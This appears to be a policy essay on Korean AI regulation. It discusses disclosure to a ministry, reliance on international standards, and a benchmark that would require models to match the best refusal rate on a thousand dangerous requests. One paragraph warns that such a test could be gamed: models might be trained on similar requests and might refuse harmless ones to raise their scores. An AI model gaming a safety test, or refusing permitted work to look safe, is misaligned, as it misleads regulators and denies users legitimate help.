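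A customer's scrutiny is a poor substitute for publication when the harm falls on someone else. An employer may never notice that its hiring software rejects good applicants for bad reasons. Korea's banks accepted flawed software for years, and independent researchers were able to expose the flaws because the programs were on people's own computers. Much AI runs on a company's own servers, so outsiders may be able to examine only what the company publishes. Parliament could protect genuine secrets by letting companies withhold particular details from the public, as long as the ministry receives the full version.

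Park recommends keeping the rules flexible by relying on international industry standards, not by leaving the law vague about what it requires and whom it covers. The history of the certificates supports this advice, because ordinary browsers soon offered the strong encryption that Korea's national method had been designed to substitute for. International standards also make it harder to favour a domestic firm. Their weakness is that companies do much of the work in standards bodies, so a regulator that adopts whatever these bodies produce is still using a company template, though more companies helped write it.

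Officials could set a moving target for AI safety too. Suppose the AI Safety Institute put the same thousand dangerous requests to every large model on sale in Korea, and the best model refused 980 of them. The ministry could require all developers to match that result within a year, then test again. Developers would be free to choose their methods, and the one with the safest model would want its competitors to catch up. This approach would also avoid copying procedures that may soon go out of date. If parliament had written Naver's 2024 framework into law, for example, developers would still have to follow a three-month evaluation cycle that Naver dropped in version 2.0.

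This could go wrong in the way the refrigerator test did. Developers would train their models on requests like those in the test, and a model could score well by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. The institute would have to keep its questions secret, replace them often and check that the models remained useful. Four to eight years between targets would be far too long for products that change every few months.

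Relative targets have a more serious problem when the possible harm is severe. Matching the most efficient refrigerator on the market is a reasonable goal even if engineers could build a better one, because the harm is only some wasted electricity. But even the safest AI model on the market may be able to help someone make a weapon. For risks of that kind, the ministry would also need a minimum level of safety that does not depend on what any developer has achieved, and the power to keep a model off the market if it falls short.
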